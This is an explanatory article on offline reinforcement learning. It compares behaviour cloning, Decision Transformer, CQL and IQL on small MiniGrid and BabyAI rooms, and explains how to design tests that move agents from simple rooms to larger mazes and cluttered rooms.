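# Training offline reinforcement-learning agents in simple rooms and testing them in harder mazes and cluttered rooms

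## What is tested when an offline agent learns in easy rooms and is scored in hard ones?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from recordings alone, such as recordings of a robot crossing a room or a game character fetching a key. The agent does not act until training is over. This is attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving as examples.

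An agent trained offline may do well because it has learned to navigate, or only because it repeats its data. Scoring it in the rooms where the data were recorded does not show which. Some researchers therefore record data in simple rooms and score the agent, without further training, in larger mazes and in rooms with extra objects. Most of the evidence comes from small grid worlds and simulated mazes in which the agent is a moving point, so it supports only tentative conclusions about real robots in real buildings.

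### Learning from a fixed dataset

At each step the agent is in a state $s$, for instance a tile and a direction to face. It takes an action $a$, receives a number called the reward, $r$, and lands in a new state. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is a trajectory. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

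$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Levine and colleagues contrast offline learning with two older arrangements. An online agent acts with its current policy, learns from the result and acts again. An off-policy agent also keeps acting, but it stores its old experience in a buffer and learns from all of it. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset that another policy, called the behaviour policy, collected once. That policy could be a person, a script or an earlier agent, and its quality may be unknown. If an online agent overrates a shortcut that is blocked by a wall, it tries the shortcut, hits the wall and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can overrate the same shortcut throughout training, because it can't try the shortcut and add the result to its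 dataset.

### The layout as a context

The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, describes a single world, so researchers use a contextual Markov decision process to describe many rooms at once. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) split each state into an underlying state and a context $c$. The environment draws $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode, and $c$ stays the same until the episode ends. For any single value of $c$, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process.

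In a navigation test the context is the layout: the arrangement of walls, doors, objects, start and goal. It settles which moves a wall blocks and where the reward lies. The available actions are the same in every layout. A policy's score is an average over layouts,

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[J(\pi, c)\right],$$

and the designer of the test chooses one set of layouts for training and another for testing. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no training on the test layouts and no data from them. The training score minus the test score is the generalisation gap. Kirk and colleagues let the agent interact with the training layouts; in the offline version, which Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, a fixed dataset of trajectories from those layouts takes the place of the interaction.

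This definition doesn't guarantee that learning on one set of layouts helps on another. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to invent sets of worlds where generalisation is impossible without prior knowledge of the new ones. Asking an agent to go from rooms to mazes is reasonable only because much stays the same. Walls still block movement, doors still open the same way, and the goal still looks the same.

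### Three tests on one small grid

Suppose a generator produces rooms like this one, with a start (A), a goal (G) and a dividing wall with one gap:

```
#######
#..#..#
#A.#..#
#.....#
#..#.G#
#..#..#
#######
```

The gap can be in any of five rows, the start on any of the ten tiles to the left of the wall, and the goal on any of the ten tiles to the right. That makes 500 layouts. A researcher records successful walks in 200 of them.

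If the test takes place in one of the 200 training rooms, the agent faces a layout it has already seen, so a lookup table that stores the recorded move for each tile of each room would pass. The test can still be hard when the recordings are poor. If no single trajectory runs from start to goal, the agent has to join parts of several, which researchers call stitching.

The other 300 rooms are unseen layouts, which come from the same generator with the same settings but do not appear in the data. The lookup table has no entries for them, so the agent must respond to where the gap and the goal are. However, the goal is still always to the right of the wall. A policy that finds the gap, goes through it and searches the right-hand side could score 100 percent on all 300 rooms and have no way of dealing with a goal on the left.

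A maze made of nine such rooms is an out-of-distribution layout, because the generator could never have produced it. The goal may lie in any direction, the agent must choose among several gaps, and the route may be longer than any in the data. A single room with a red ball stuck in its only gap is also out-of-distribution, although it is no bigger than before. The right-hand habit starts to hurt performance in these layouts, which is the reason to test on harder ones. However, failures in the maze are harder to explain, since it is more difficult as well as unfamiliar.

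Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction among identical training and test environments, different environments from one distribution, and environments from different distributions. Two terms they borrow from language research fit the last case well. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts, such as a familiar room and a familiar ball in an arrangement that did not appear in training. Productivity is the ability to go beyond the length seen in training, as a bigger maze requires.

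Whether a maze's size makes it out-of-distribution depends on the sizes in the agent's training data. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on random square mazes with sides from 3 to 25. A 25-by-25 maze is a new layout of a familiar size for those agents, but it is out-of-distribution for an agent whose data stop at 9 by 9.

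### Two meanings of "OOD"

The offline RL literature applies "OOD" (out-of-distribution) to actions at least as often as to environments. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) defines out-of-distribution actions as actions that do not occur in the dataset. The problems these actions cause do not depend on the rooms being new.

It comes from the way many agents learn. A value-based agent estimates $Q(s, a)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A common method, Q-learning, pulls each estimate towards the target

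$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The maximum runs over every action, including those that no recording shows in $s'$. For these the neural network can only extrapolate. Some of its guesses come out too high, the maximum tends to pick those, and the error passes back to earlier states. In the small room above, suppose that every recorded walk goes straight through the gap and on to the goal. Nobody ever steps left from the tile just beyond the gap, so "left" is an out-of-distribution action there, even if the agent never leaves that one layout.

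Random wandering in small rooms may cover every action in every state there, but a nine-room maze is still an out-of-distribution layout for an agent trained on that data. The usual remedy for actions the data doesn't cover is pessimism, which means deliberately giving them low value estimates. How pessimism affects an agent in a new room is a separate question. Weltevrede and colleagues note that earlier work recommended milder pessimism because it helps with unseen actions, but that nobody had shown whether this advice extends to new environments.

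Papers do not always separate the two uses. Mediratta and colleagues mention generalising to new states and avoiding out-of-distribution actions in the same sentence, as two things offline methods might have to do. A third use concerns states. Park (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, traces much of the weak performance of offline agents to test-time states outside the training data. An agent can reach such a state in a familiar room by drifting off the recorded paths.

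### MiniGrid and BabyAI

Many of the rooms in this research come from MiniGrid, a fast, deliberately simple grid world, and from BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks that runs on it. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced both. Each tile holds at most one object: a wall, door, key, ball, box or goal, in one of six colours. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. A locked door needs a key of the same colour.

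The agent sees only a square of seven by seven tiles in the direction it faces, and it cannot see through walls or closed doors. Its context is therefore only partly visible, and in a maze it may need to remember where it has been. Three integers describe each tile: the type of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. In BabyAI the agent also receives a written instruction in a small, strictly defined subset of English, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". The instruction leaves out intermediate steps, such as finding the key if the door is locked.

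Reward comes only on completion. An agent that finishes in $n$ steps, out of a maximum of $n_{max}$, receives

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{n}{n_{max}}.$$

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finishes in 20 steps earns a reward of 0.82, one that finishes on the last step earns 0.1, and one that doesn't finish earns nothing. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues use a simpler main score, the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task within the limit.

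MiniGrid suits easy-to-hard tests because researchers can change the size of the grid, the number of rooms or the number of objects. Most of its environments also generate a different room for each episode, as *Rank the Episodes* (2021) describes.

Benchmarks define "level" differently. In BabyAI, a level is a whole distribution of missions, each of which pairs an instruction with a starting layout. In Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with computer-generated stages, a level is one particular layout. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained an imitation agent on a million demonstrations for each of BabyAI's 19 levels, and success fell from 100 percent on the simplest level to 77 percent on the hardest. Each agent was scored on missions from the same level as its demonstrations, so these results show how hard each level is to learn, not how an agent trained on the simplest level would do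 on the hardest.

### Larger mazes that bring their own data

The best-known maze benchmarks in offline reinforcement learning have the same limitation. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) includes three mazes of increasing size, "umaze", "medium" and "large". In one version the agent steers a ball, and in another a four-legged robot. For the ball, a controller collected data in each maze separately by following a planner's waypoints to random goals. It took one million steps in the smallest maze, two million in the medium and four million in the large.

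An agent scored in the large maze has therefore trained on recordings from the large maze. Fu and colleagues designed the task to test stitching, which they contrast with "relying on generalization outside of the dataset". The large maze was hard for most methods, but its walls were not new to them. D4RL labels some tasks "training" and others "evaluation", but these labels concern tuning. Researchers may adjust an algorithm's settings on the first group and report final scores on the second.

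*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) adds a larger "giant" maze and a "teleport" maze where some tiles send the agent to a random exit. Each maze again comes with its own datasets. In the "stitch" datasets, no trajectory is longer than four cells, so the agent may have to join as many as eight of them. Each task is tested on five preset pairs of start and goal, with slight random shifts. A pair that never occurs in the data is, strictly, a new layout, but the walls are the same as in the data, so an agent can do well by knowing that one maze thoroughly.

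Training and testing in the same maze is still normal practice. A table in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a separate D4RL file for each maze, and *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports its OGBench results by maze and dataset. The latter's results show that the training data matters even when the maze stays the same. In one large maze, HIQL, a value-based method that chooses intermediate goals, reached 91 percent success after training on long trajectories and 67 percent after training on short ones.

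### From online agents to offline ones

Researchers first measured overfitting to training layouts in online agents. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and trained agents on anything from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. Agents with 100 training levels solved about 99 percent of those levels and 67 percent of new ones. With 16,000 levels, the gap for the same network was under two points (89 percent against 88). Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 percent of the training mazes and 68 percent of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes. In both environments, the training and test levels came from the same generator. In 2018, Justesen and co-workers had also varied the difficulty between training and test, and Cobbe and colleagues report that those agents regularly overfitted to the training distribution.

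Benchmarks for offline agents came later. Kirk and colleagues listed offline generalisation in their survey among the settings that lacked them. Mediratta and colleagues observed that existing datasets mostly came from single environments. They published what they describe as the first benchmark for offline generalisation, with 200 Procgen levels for training, 50 for tuning and 100 for testing. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also uses 200 training levels and tests on unseen ones. In both cases the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. Weltevrede and colleagues state explicitly that their work covers only test contexts from the training distribution.

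## How do the competing agents choose actions from recorded data?

The agents in these tests can all learn from the same recordings, but they learn different things from them. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Decision Transformer also copies actions, but takes into account how well each recording turned out. Value-based agents estimate the future reward of each action and pick the one with the highest estimate.

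The differences are easiest to follow in one small room, where two routes lead from a junction (J) to the goal:

```
#######
#..J..#
#G#A#.#
#.###.#
#.....#
#######
```

The agent starts at A, facing up, with a limit of 20 steps. It moves as in MiniGrid, where the same action in the same state always has the same result by default (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023, *Minigrid & Miniworld*). The dataset contains two walks. The good walk turns left at the junction and reaches the goal in 6 steps. The poor walk turns right, goes all the way round and reaches the goal in 16. Both count as successes, but MiniGrid's reward formula, $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{max}$, gives the good walk 0.73 and the poor walk 0.28.

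For simplicity, the state in this example is a picture of the whole room, including the agent's position and direction, and the discount factor is 1 unless stated otherwise. At the junction the agent faces a wall. The recordings contain two of its seven actions there, "turn left" and "turn right". The other five would do nothing, but the recordings don't show this.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning. The network receives a recorded state and learns to predict the recorded action, by minimising

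$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the actions in the data.

At the junction, the data contain one left turn and one right turn, so the loss is lowest when the agent gives each turn a probability of one half. After the turn, every state has only one recorded action, so the agent follows the recorded path to the goal. Its success rate is 100 percent and its average reward is 0.505. It can't learn to favour the shorter route, because the loss doesn't include the reward.

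Behaviour cloning depends heavily on who made the recordings. In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues sorted the trajectories of several simulated walking robots by total reward and trained agents on different shares of them. Cloning did best on the top 20 to 40 percent and got much worse as they added the rest.

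### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to recorded trajectories. Each step of a trajectory becomes three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode,

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

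The network receives the last $K$ steps, where $K$ is the context length, and predicts the next action. It can't look at later tokens. For separate actions such as MiniGrid's, the loss is

$$L_{DT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{t-K+1:t},\, s_{t-K+1:t},\, a_{t-K+1:t-1}\right)\right].$$

This is the cloning loss with two additions, the recent history and the return-to-go.

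In the example, all the reward arrives at the last step, so the return-to-go is 0.73 throughout the good walk and 0.28 throughout the poor one. The network learns to turn left at the junction when the return-to-go is 0.73 and right when it is 0.28. During a test, nobody knows the return in advance, so the researcher chooses a target return. The agent starts with that target as its return-to-go and, after each action, subtracts any reward it receives. If the target is 0.73, it turns left. If the target is 0.95, which neither walk achieved, it has to extrapolate.

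Decision Transformer never searches for the action with the highest estimated value, so it does not need pessimism. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching Decision Transformer's "central limitation", and researchers have proposed many variants to improve it. Two other sequence-model agents, LEAP and GenPlan, revise a whole series of planned actions before moving.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that the difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward the agent has already received. In theory, only the latest return-to-go helps to choose the next action. In MiniGrid the older ones are redundant because they repeat the same number until the episode ends. Wang and colleagues removed the returns-to-go from the transformer's input and used only the latest one to adjust its output.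 This cut the input from $3K$ tokens to $2K$ and improved scores on three simulated walking tasks.

Context length matters more in mazes. A MiniGrid agent normally sees only part of its surroundings, and a Decision Transformer's only memory is its context. Bhargava and colleagues used a context of 20 steps for the walking robots, which would cover a whole episode in the junction room but only a fifth of a 100-step trip through a maze.

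### Q-learning and the actions nobody recorded

The Q-learning target becomes a loss function when a network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ learns to match it:

$$L_{TD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\hat\theta$ is a slowly updated copy of the weights that keeps the target stable.

In the example, both walks begin with a step from A to the junction. The target for that step is the highest value among the seven actions at the junction. The data support 0.73 for "turn left" and 0.28 for "turn right", but no recording corrects the values of the other five. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for "forward". The target becomes 0.9, and the trained agent walks into the wall until its 20 steps run out, scoring zero even though both recordings reached the goal.

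In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error and tested its effects on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent learned by controlling the robot, while a second learned from exactly the same data without ever acting. The second did much worse in every trial. When the offline agent instead learned from a million steps taken by an expert, it soon settled on actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew uncontrollably.

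Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones in each state, then uses a Q-network to choose the best proposal. At a junction where the data contain only two turns, the Q-network would compare only those turns.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, leaves every action available but lowers the values of those the data do not support. This is the standard example of pessimism. A common version minimises

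$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{TD},$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives the share of each action among the recordings in a state. The logarithm is a soft maximum, which is large whenever any action has a high value. The next part subtracts the average value of the recorded actions. Minimising the difference pushes high values down and recorded values up, while $L_{TD}$ pulls the recorded actions back towards the rewards in the data. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

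In the example, the values are 0.9 for "forward", 0.73 for "turn left" and 0.28 for "turn right". If the other four actions have a value of 0, the first update from the penalty lowers "forward" by a relative amount of 0.25 and each of those four by 0.10. On the same scale, it raises "turn left" by 0.29 and "turn right" by 0.37. Repeated updates bring "forward" below the two recorded turns. However, the penalty raises "turn right", the worse turn, more than "turn left", so only $L_{TD}$ keeps "turn left" ahead.

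There is a simple reason for this. The expression in the large brackets can be rewritten as

$$-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\left[\log \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}\right],$$

which is the behaviour cloning loss for a policy that turns Q-values into probabilities. A small $\alpha$ leaves something close to Q-learning, with its overestimates. A very large one narrows the gap between the two turns, because the data contain each of them once.

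Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the agent's policy does not exceed its true value in the recorded states. The estimate can still be far too low. Kim and Oh (2026) address this in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by learning from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that collected the data. Their method consistently beat single-step methods on the D4RL benchmark.

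### Implicit Q-Learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid unrecorded actions altogether. Their method, IQL, trains a second network, $V_\psi(s)$, to estimate the value of a good recorded action in each state. It uses two losses:

$$L_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|u^2\right], \qquad u = Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a) - V_\psi(s),$$

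$$L_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma V_\psi(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right].$$

The first is expectile regression, an asymmetric form of least squares. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V$ approaches the average value of the recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V$ moves up towards the value of the best recorded action.

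At the junction the minimum is at

$$V = 0.73\,\tau + 0.28\,(1-\tau),$$

which gives 0.505 for $\tau = 0.5$, 0.685 for $\tau = 0.9$ and about 0.726 for $\tau = 0.99$. The value of "forward" never enters the calculation. The second loss then passes $V$ back to earlier states.

IQL learns $V$ and $Q$ separately so that it doesn't overvalue an action that turned out well by luck. $Q$ averages over the possible results of an action, and $V$ is optimistic only about which action is chosen. This matters in environments like OGBench's teleport maze, where a bad step can lead to a good exit by chance, but it makes no difference in the junction room.

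These values still don't tell the agent what to do, so IQL finishes with weighted imitation. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes this loss as

$$L_\pi(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\left(\beta\,(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\psi(s))\right)\log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\right].$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is behaviour cloning. As $\beta$ grows, actions with above-average values get more weight. In the example, the good turn gets $e^{0.45\beta}$ times the weight of the poor one, so the agent turns left 79 percent of the time with $\beta = 3$ and 99 percent with $\beta = 10$.

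### Scores on familiar tasks

No method performs best everywhere, even when tested in the environment that produced the data. Bhargava and colleagues compared Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning on three walking robots from D4RL. With a reward at every step, CQL averaged 84 and Decision Transformer 78, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. When the whole reward came at the last step, CQL fell to 41, while Decision Transformer scored 77. Behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, scored 39. This is probably because CQL had to pass a single reward back through many steps, whereas the return-to-go gave Decision Transformer the same information directly at every step.

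Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that the best method for a four-legged robot depended on the dataset and the reward. They first used a sparse reward of 1 for the best quarter of trajectories and 0 for the rest. With this reward, Decision Transformer scored 121 on a mixture of expert and mediocre data, CQL 103 and IQL 86. On varied data from an agent still in training, CQL scored 72, Decision Transformer 66 and IQL 42. With frequent rewards, IQL came first on three of the four datasets. Each score came from only four training runs, and some scores varied widely between runs.

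MiniGrid rewards are closer to the sparse version in Bhargava and colleagues' experiment, as they grade each success and arrive only at the end. That favours Decision Transformer, but the reward formula also matters. *NAVIX* (2024), which presents a faster version of MiniGrid, points out that the reward depends on the number of steps taken, which is not part of the state. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the state includes any past information that affects the reward. Suppose a third walk in the junction room starts with eight turns on the spot, then follows the good route. Its final step looks identical to that of the good walk but earns 0.37 instead of 0.73. Q-learning pulls the value of that step towards both numbers, while Decision Transformer can tell the walks apart by their returns.

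NAVIX instead gives a reward of 1 for completion and 0 otherwise. Both original walks then have a return-to-go of 1 at every step, so Decision Transformer cannot distinguish the better turn and again chooses each equally often. A value-based agent with a discount factor of 0.99 estimates 0.96 for the left turn and 0.87 for the right, so it still takes the short route. A small change to the reward can therefore reverse which kind of agent performs better.

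### Predictions for a moved wall

The definitions above suggest how each agent might fail in a new layout, but these predictions still need to be tested in experiments. A network trained on hundreds of rooms may do better than one trained on two walks.

Suppose someone puts a wall on the tile just left of the junction. The long route still works and takes 16 steps. Every state is now new, because the picture of the room has changed. An agent that has learned from many layouts that walls block movement might turn right at once. The worst case is a network that responds as if the new wall were not there:

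| Agent | Chance of turning right | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50% | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, request 0.73 | near 0% | near 0% |
| Decision Transformer, request 0.28 | near 100% | near 100% |
| CQL, highest value | 0% | 0% |
| IQL, $\beta = 3$, random choice by probability | 21% | 21% |

In this case, the agents that learned the most about the training room do worst in the altered one. Behaviour cloning succeeds half the time only because it never learned which route was shorter, so a good score in a single altered room is weak evidence that an agent can navigate.

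An agent that turns left will probably stay stuck. The recordings contain only one action for that tile and direction, "forward", and the cloning loss doesn't teach the agent what to do when moving forward fails. The agent bumps into the wall, sees the same picture and bumps into it again. Decision Transformer has the failed attempts in its context, but no example of a recovery to copy. More varied recordings would help, especially if some contained mistakes followed by corrections.

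Pessimism could make this worse. CQL lowers the value of turning back at that tile because nobody turned back there in the data. Its guarantee doesn't help, since Kumar and colleagues note that training never evaluates states outside the dataset, although the policy may reach such states in a test. In the altered room, the values come entirely from the network's extrapolation and can be too high or too low. This is also true of IQL, which avoids unrecorded actions during training but may still reach unrecorded states in a test. An agent that plans with a learned model of how moves work might predict that the route is blocked, if its model represents the new wall correctly.

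### Predictions for a larger maze

Small errors matter more in a larger maze because the agent has to take more steps. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. It completes a 6-step route 94 percent of the time and a 60-step route 55 percent of the time.

The recordings in the junction room never start more than 16 actions from the goal, so a value network has to estimate the values of places much farther away in the maze. Those estimates also need to be more precise, because a detour changes an action's value less when the goal is far away. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step detour lowers the value of an action by 0.09 at the junction, by 0.06 when the goal is 50 steps away, and by about 0.01 when it is 200 steps away. An error too small to affect the agent's choice in the training room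 could therefore make it go the wrong way in the maze.

Decision Transformer may be asked for a return that is impossible in the test layout. The best possible return is $1 - 0.9\,n^*/n_{max}$, where $n^*$ is the length of the shortest route and $n_{max}$ is the step cap. A larger maze lowers this return only if the shortest route grows by a larger factor than the cap. In BabyAI, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues set a higher cap for larger environments and longer instructions.

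Two sets of expert recordings provide realistic route lengths. The Farama Foundation's *optimal v0* dataset for a BabyAI task in a single room has 1,000 episodes with an average of 4.5 steps. Younis's *optimal v0* dataset for GoTo, a task in a maze of nine rooms, averages 52.4 steps. The table combines these averages with illustrative step caps:

| Layout | Route length | Step cap | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
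| Single room | 4.5 | 50 | 0.92 |
| Nine-room maze | 52.4 | 100 | 0.53 |
| Nine-room maze | 52.4 | 200 | 0.76 |
| Nine-room maze | 52.4 | 450 | 0.90 |

If the step cap grows ninefold with the number of rooms, a requested return of 0.92 is only slightly too high for an average route. With a cap of 100, only a route of about 9 steps or fewer could earn it. How much the request is too high also depends on the reward formula. For the 3D version of a four-room task, the formula in the Farama Foundation's *FourRooms* documentation subtracts only 0.2 times the share of steps used. Under that formula, the 52-step route with a cap of 100 would earn 0.90.

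If the requested return is impossible, the agent still acts, but its network receives a combination of state and return that never occurred in training, so the action may be good or bad. The requested return also doesn't adjust for lost time. It falls only when the agent receives a reward, and MiniGrid gives no reward until the end of the episode, so an agent that starts with a return-to-go of 0.92 still has 0.92 after wandering for 80 steps. Decision Transformer also learns a separate embedding for each time step, and training never adjusts the embeddings for steps beyond the longest training episode.

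Lowering the request to 0.53 makes it achievable but may not help. In the single room, a return of 0.53 meant a slow walk of 26 steps, so the lower request could lead the agent to copy detours. If all the recordings came from experts, they may not include any return that low. Researchers can check for this by running the same agent in the same mazes with several requests. If success varies a lot with the request, part of the apparent failure to navigate is due to the choice of request.

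## How is an easy-to-hard test designed?

An agent that trains in single rooms and fails in a maze may have trouble with long routes, with doorways or with a requested return that no route can achieve. A test can separate these causes only if its designer controls what changes between training and test. The designer must decide what generates the training layouts, who or what records the data, what becomes harder, what stays the same and what information the agent receives.

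### Generating the training layouts

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simple generator for mazes in which the agent is a moving point. The generator places walls at random on a 4-by-4 grid, but the open cells must all connect and must make up between 50 and 75 percent of the grid. The percentage limit alone would allow 38,506 grids, and requiring the open cells to connect reduces that number. A test maze is out-of-distribution if the generator could never produce it, as with a 5-by-5 maze or one with 14 open cells. A new 4-by-4 maze that follows both rules is unseen but still in-distribution.

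The number of layouts matters separately from the amount of data. Sobal and colleagues spread one million recorded steps over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, so the number of episodes per layout fell from 2,000 to 250. Because the total amount of data stays the same, any improvement with more layouts is due to variety. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies sequence models that control several agents at once, also identifies the variety of training tasks as a key factor in narrowing the generalisation gap.

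Test layouts must not repeat training layouts, and a new random seed does not guarantee this. If an agent has trained on 200 of the 500 possible versions of the small room with one gap, about 40 percent of newly generated rooms will repeat ones from training. Comparing the test grids directly with the training grids is safer.

### Recording the data

The training data can come from an expert, a random policy or a mixture of the two. In *Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained LEAP on 500 optimal demonstrations for each BabyAI level. Sobal and colleagues used random actions from random starting points. The Farama Foundation offers both expert and random recordings of a four-room MiniGrid task.

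The expert's view of the grid matters as much as how well it moves. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built a bot for BabyAI that remembers which tiles it has seen and explores until it finds the goal, so it uses only information it has gathered along the way. The expert in the Farama Foundation's four-room data sees the whole grid and goes straight to the goal. An agent with a 7-by-7 view often lacks the information that determined which door that expert chose. It can memorise the choice in the training rooms, but it has no basis for choosing in new ones.

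Random recordings avoid this problem but contain few successes, especially in mazes. A compromise is to mix the two, as Chen and colleagues did in one experiment by replacing a quarter of the expert's actions with random ones. In another, they made 20 percent of turns fail, so the demonstrations had to include the kind of corrections an agent needs when it gets stuck at an unfamiliar wall.

"The same amount of data" can mean the same number of episodes or the same number of steps. Younis's *Optimal* dataset for a single room has as many episodes as Younis's dataset for a nine-room maze, but the maze data gives an agent almost twelve times as many examples of what to do next because the routes are longer.

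### Properties that can become harder

Six properties account for most easy-to-hard tests in grid worlds. Few of them change alone:

| Property | Example, easy to hard | What usually changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid size | 10×10 to 19×19 | Route length |
| Number of rooms | Four to nine | Grid size, number of doors, route length |
| Doors | Open, closed, locked | Actions needed; locked doors also need keys |
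| Objects | None to 14 | Free floor, number of wrong targets |
| Number of goals | One to two | Total route length, need for memory |
| Path length | 5–8 cells to 13–16 | Nothing else, if the mazes stay the same |

The number of loops in a maze is a further property, which affects how many routes lead to the goal.

Path length is the easiest source of difficulty to isolate. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained agents on 25 random mazes on a 10-by-10 grid and tested them on 20 new ones. Start and goal were 5 to 8 cells apart in the easy tasks, 9 to 12 in the medium ones and 13 to 16 in the hard ones. The maze generator, grid size and agent's input stayed the same, so path length alone accounts for any differences among the three scores.

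The effect of doors is harder to isolate. If every door in the training data is open, an expert never needs the "toggle" action, so a test with closed doors combines an out-of-distribution layout with an out-of-distribution action. A value-based agent with strong pessimism may locate the door correctly and still not open it. To test navigation alone, the designer should include some closed doors in the training rooms.

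### BabyAI levels change several properties at once

Chen and colleagues list the settings of the BabyAI levels they used. Four of them appear below, with the number of floor tiles added:

| Level | Grid | Rooms | Objects | Doors | Floor tiles, without doorways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocalS7N5 | 7×7 | 1 | 5 | None | 25 |
| GoToLocalS8N7 | 8×8 | 1 | 7 | None | 36 |
| GoToObjMazeS4 | 10×10 | 9 | 1 | Open | 36 |
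| GoToObjMazeS7 | 19×19 | 9 | 1 | Open | 225 |

The Farama Foundation's *Go To Local* page explains the names of the single-room levels: S gives the size of the room and N the number of distractors. The size includes the walls. Since neighbouring rooms share a wall, a maze with $k$ rooms along each side, each of size $s$, has a side of

$$k(s-1)+1,$$

which is 10 for three rooms of size 4 and 19 for three rooms of size 7.

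Suppose an agent trains on GoToLocalS8N7 and is tested on GoToObjMazeS4. The test has nine rooms instead of one, with doorways between them. Each room is two tiles across instead of six, so the total floor area stays the same. The number of objects drops from seven to one, which is presumably the goal. The doorways or the narrow rooms could lower the agent's score, and the lack of clutter could offset part of the drop.

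Other pairs of levels differ in fewer ways. Going from GoToObjMazeS4 to GoToObjMazeS7 makes the rooms larger but keeps their number the same, although routes also get longer. The Farama Foundation's *Go To* page also lists sizes 5 and 6, so the full series has grids with sides of 10, 13, 16 and 19. The size-4 maze also comes in a version with two rooms along each side, which allows a comparison of four rooms with nine.

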